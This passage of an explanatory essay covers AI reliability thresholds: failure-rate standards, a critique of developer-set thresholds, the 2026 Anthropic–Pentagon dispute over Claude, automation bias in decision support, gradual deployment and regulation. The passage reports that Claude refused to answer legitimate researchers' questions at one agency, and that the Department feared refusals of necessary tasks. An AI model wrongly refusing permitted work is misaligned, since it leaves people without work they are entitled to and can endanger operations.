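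Two copies of the same language model wouldn't give the hospital this benefit, because they would tend to misread the same notes. A conventional program with fixed dose limits makes different mistakes. It would stop the thousandfold overdose but miss a case where the usual dose had replaced a rare one.

### What the standards say

Papers often quote required failure rates loosely. The figure of one failure in a billion flight hours comes from American and European regulators' guidance on large aircraft. It applies separately to each failure condition that would be catastrophic, such as losing control of the aircraft. The regulators do not set a numerical failure rate for software. They set requirements for how engineers develop and check it, which are stricter when a failure would be worse.

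IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, and the limit depends on whether the system acts only when something goes wrong or works continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the system has to act | Chance of dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
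| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Khlaaf and Myers West give the rates only for systems that act on demand, and describe level 4 as more than 99.99 per cent safe. That figure would be a misleading target for a system in continuous use. A train's brake controller that worked in 99.99 per cent of hours would fail about once every 14 months of running.

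Their paper also quotes the engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, giving a target for nuclear power as both 10^−8 deaths per person per year and 0.1 deaths per million people. These figures differ by a factor of ten, because 10^−8 is 0.01 per million. Anyone who adopts a threshold should check the number and its units against the original document.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

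Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have replaced established risk thresholds with weaker ones, particularly for military uses. They start from Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. He thought technologists in a democracy should do the technical job of estimating risks but should not decide whether to accept them. For AI, no public body has decided which risks to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say developers have made that decision themselves, and justify faster adoption and lower standards by citing a supposed arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence.

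AI developers have changed the meaning of some technical terms from engineering. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings. AI developers often use the word for alignment, which means making a model follow human intentions, or for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. An engineer's safety case shows that a system meets a threshold set in advance, but Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set the threshold. Other proposed safety cases are meant to show that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or give a probability.

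Their other main argument is that nobody can assure the safety of a model that has no stated use. The hazards of the medication model come from doses, patients and tired staff, and a general-purpose model on its own involves none of these. A developer can report that such a model does well on a thousand tasks, but there is no requirement against which to judge the result.

This argument is persuasive about harm from systems that malfunction, but less so about harm from systems that do what a malicious user wants. A criminal who wants to break into a network doesn't state a use in advance, so a developer has to ask what the model could do in anyone's hands, which capability tests address. Khlaaf and Myers West regard misuse as an old problem that falls outside the usual engineering definition of a hazard, though they accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability tests. They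 also claim that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 proof on the unit distance problem. Their argument about warfare needs only the weaker claim that nobody has shown these models to be reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that developers' thresholds often leave out the acceptable level of harm. OpenAI defines its Critical level by what a model can do, and doesn't say how many successful attacks would be tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on thresholds, including how many deaths are acceptable, and admit that this could take decades. Until then, they want militaries to keep applying existing standards.

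### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed openly about whether Claude was reliable enough for a particular use. The department was using versions of Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

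In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February), Amodei (2026) accepted that weapons that choose and attack targets without a person may prove critical for national defence, but wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make these systems more reliable, but the Department had not accepted. In remarks carried by WBUR (2026), he called the "basic unpredictability" of AI models an unsolved technical problem. He also asked who would oversee an army of drones that needed no human soldiers.

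Amodei objects to mass surveillance mainly because of the harm AI could do by working well. He argues that it can assemble scattered records of people's movements and browsing into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law hasn't caught up. More reliable models would make this worse. His objection to weapons is mainly that AI could fail, so better reliability would remove much of it. But his statement gives neither a measured failure rate nor the rate a weapon would have to meet, so a reader can't tell how far current models fall short.

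The Department objected mainly to a supplier making the decision. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "veto power" over it. The Nation (2026) reports that senior officials said uncrewed weapons would always be under human oversight and that they had no intention of using AI for domestic surveillance. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, accused him of wanting to personally control the military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Amodei said in his statement that military decisions belong to the Department, not to private companies.

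The Department also had its own reliability argument, that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. The district court found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Still, a hazard analysis of a military system should include wrongful refusals as well as wrongful attacks, and designers may have to accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

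On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

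In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Department. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court held that the Department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Department considered necessary. The majority did not dispute the California ruling, but found that the law in its own case didn't require a bad motive.

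On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November. The case is about the government's treatment of Anthropic, so it won't establish whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

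### When a person makes the final decision

In a comment on the dispute, Khlaaf argued that Anthropic was wrong to treat autonomous weapons differently from decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence or recommend targets but leave the decision to a person. She calls the difference superficial in practice because people tend to accept what a computer recommends (automation bias). She concludes that if models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support. According to Amodei, the Department was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

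Whether Khlaaf is right depends on how many mistakes people catch, as with the employee who checks an airline agent's refunds. Catching mistakes takes time and independent information. In the MASAI trial, radiologists could compare the software's marks with the mammogram itself. An officer who has one minute and sees only a name and a score has nothing to check the score against. Khlaaf's argument is strong for that officer, but weaker for an analyst who can check a summary against the original document. She also writes, without giving a source, that generative models are often only 50 per cent accurate. Accuracy varies too much between tasks for any single figure to be right, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

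Errors are harder to catch when one system's output feeds into another. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an Israeli algorithm that used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area of Gaza that an attack might hit. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Someone who saw only the estimate could not have noticed these omissions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't cover decision-support systems. According to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, Congress and the public often can't find out how effective and safe the Pentagon's AI systems are, and the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons. Khlaaf said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that proper testing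 usually takes much longer than the Pentagon's timescales for four recent AI contracts allow.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Strict thresholds can also do harm, because the people a system would replace make mistakes too. Suppose the hospital's doctors write one dangerous order in every 2,000 and the model would draft one in every 5,000. With 30,000 orders a month, that is 15 dangerous orders from the doctors or 6 dangerous drafts from the model. If doctors catch 70 per cent of those drafts, only about 2 of the 6 reach the pharmacists. The model's error rate is above the limit of one in 10,000, but each month without the model gives the pharmacists about 13 more dangerous orders to catch, or nearly 80 over a six-month delay.

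Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably. This is a good reason not to rely on average error rates. A doctor's slip usually affects one patient, but a faulty software update can affect every order that day. Pharmacists also have years of practice at spotting doctors' mistakes, but not the model's. The human baseline still matters, because if the hospital rejects the model, its doctors will go on writing the orders. The best comparison is between the whole process with the model and the whole process without it, including the checks in each, as in the MASAI trial. The hospital also can't calculate the harm from delay until it has tested the model well enough to know its error rate.

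Gathering evidence through gradual deployment is one way to shorten the wait, and self-driving cars are a well-documented example. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how much driving would prove the cars safe. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't prove safety before the public starts using the cars.

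Waymo, a robotaxi company, first tested its cars with a person at the wheel, then extended its driverless service city by city. In 2025, its researchers published a comparison with human drivers that covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, so the data are weak evidence about deaths. They are better evidence about injuries, which are far more common. Although the researchers work for Waymo, the company publishes crash data that outsiders can analyse.

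Gradual deployment suits robotaxis because crashes are easy to count, human drivers' crash rates provide a baseline, and the company can take its cars off the road. But other road users haven't agreed to take part in the experiment, which is a reason to require good evidence before the first driverless trip. The hospital could also deploy its system gradually, starting with drugs that are hard to overdose on. Gradual deployment is much harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because wars differ from one another, enemies adapt, and often nobody can establish afterwards who was a civilian.

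### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems resemble parts of the assurance process. A provider must state the system's purpose, analyse its risks, and test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and its instructions must state its accuracy. The Act doesn't set a minimum figure, and for many uses the provider assesses its own compliance. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems solely for military use.

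In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, and the maker must state the software's intended use. Makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually takes less evidence than a trial like MASAI. The highest-risk devices need direct evidence that they are safe and effective. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, so the maker doesn't need a new review for every update.

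A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The maker of a drafting tool might claim this exemption. The law would then rely on doctors to check each draft, so the hospital would need to measure how often doctors do so.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them in advertising. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, and a 2025 order required it to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. In another case that year, which was also settled, the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when independent testing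 found 53 per cent accuracy on general text.

The FTC doesn't approve products before they go on sale, and it brought both cases after the companies had advertised to customers. The hospital can apply the same rule earlier by asking the supplier for the test behind each claim and checking whether that test used orders like the hospital's own.
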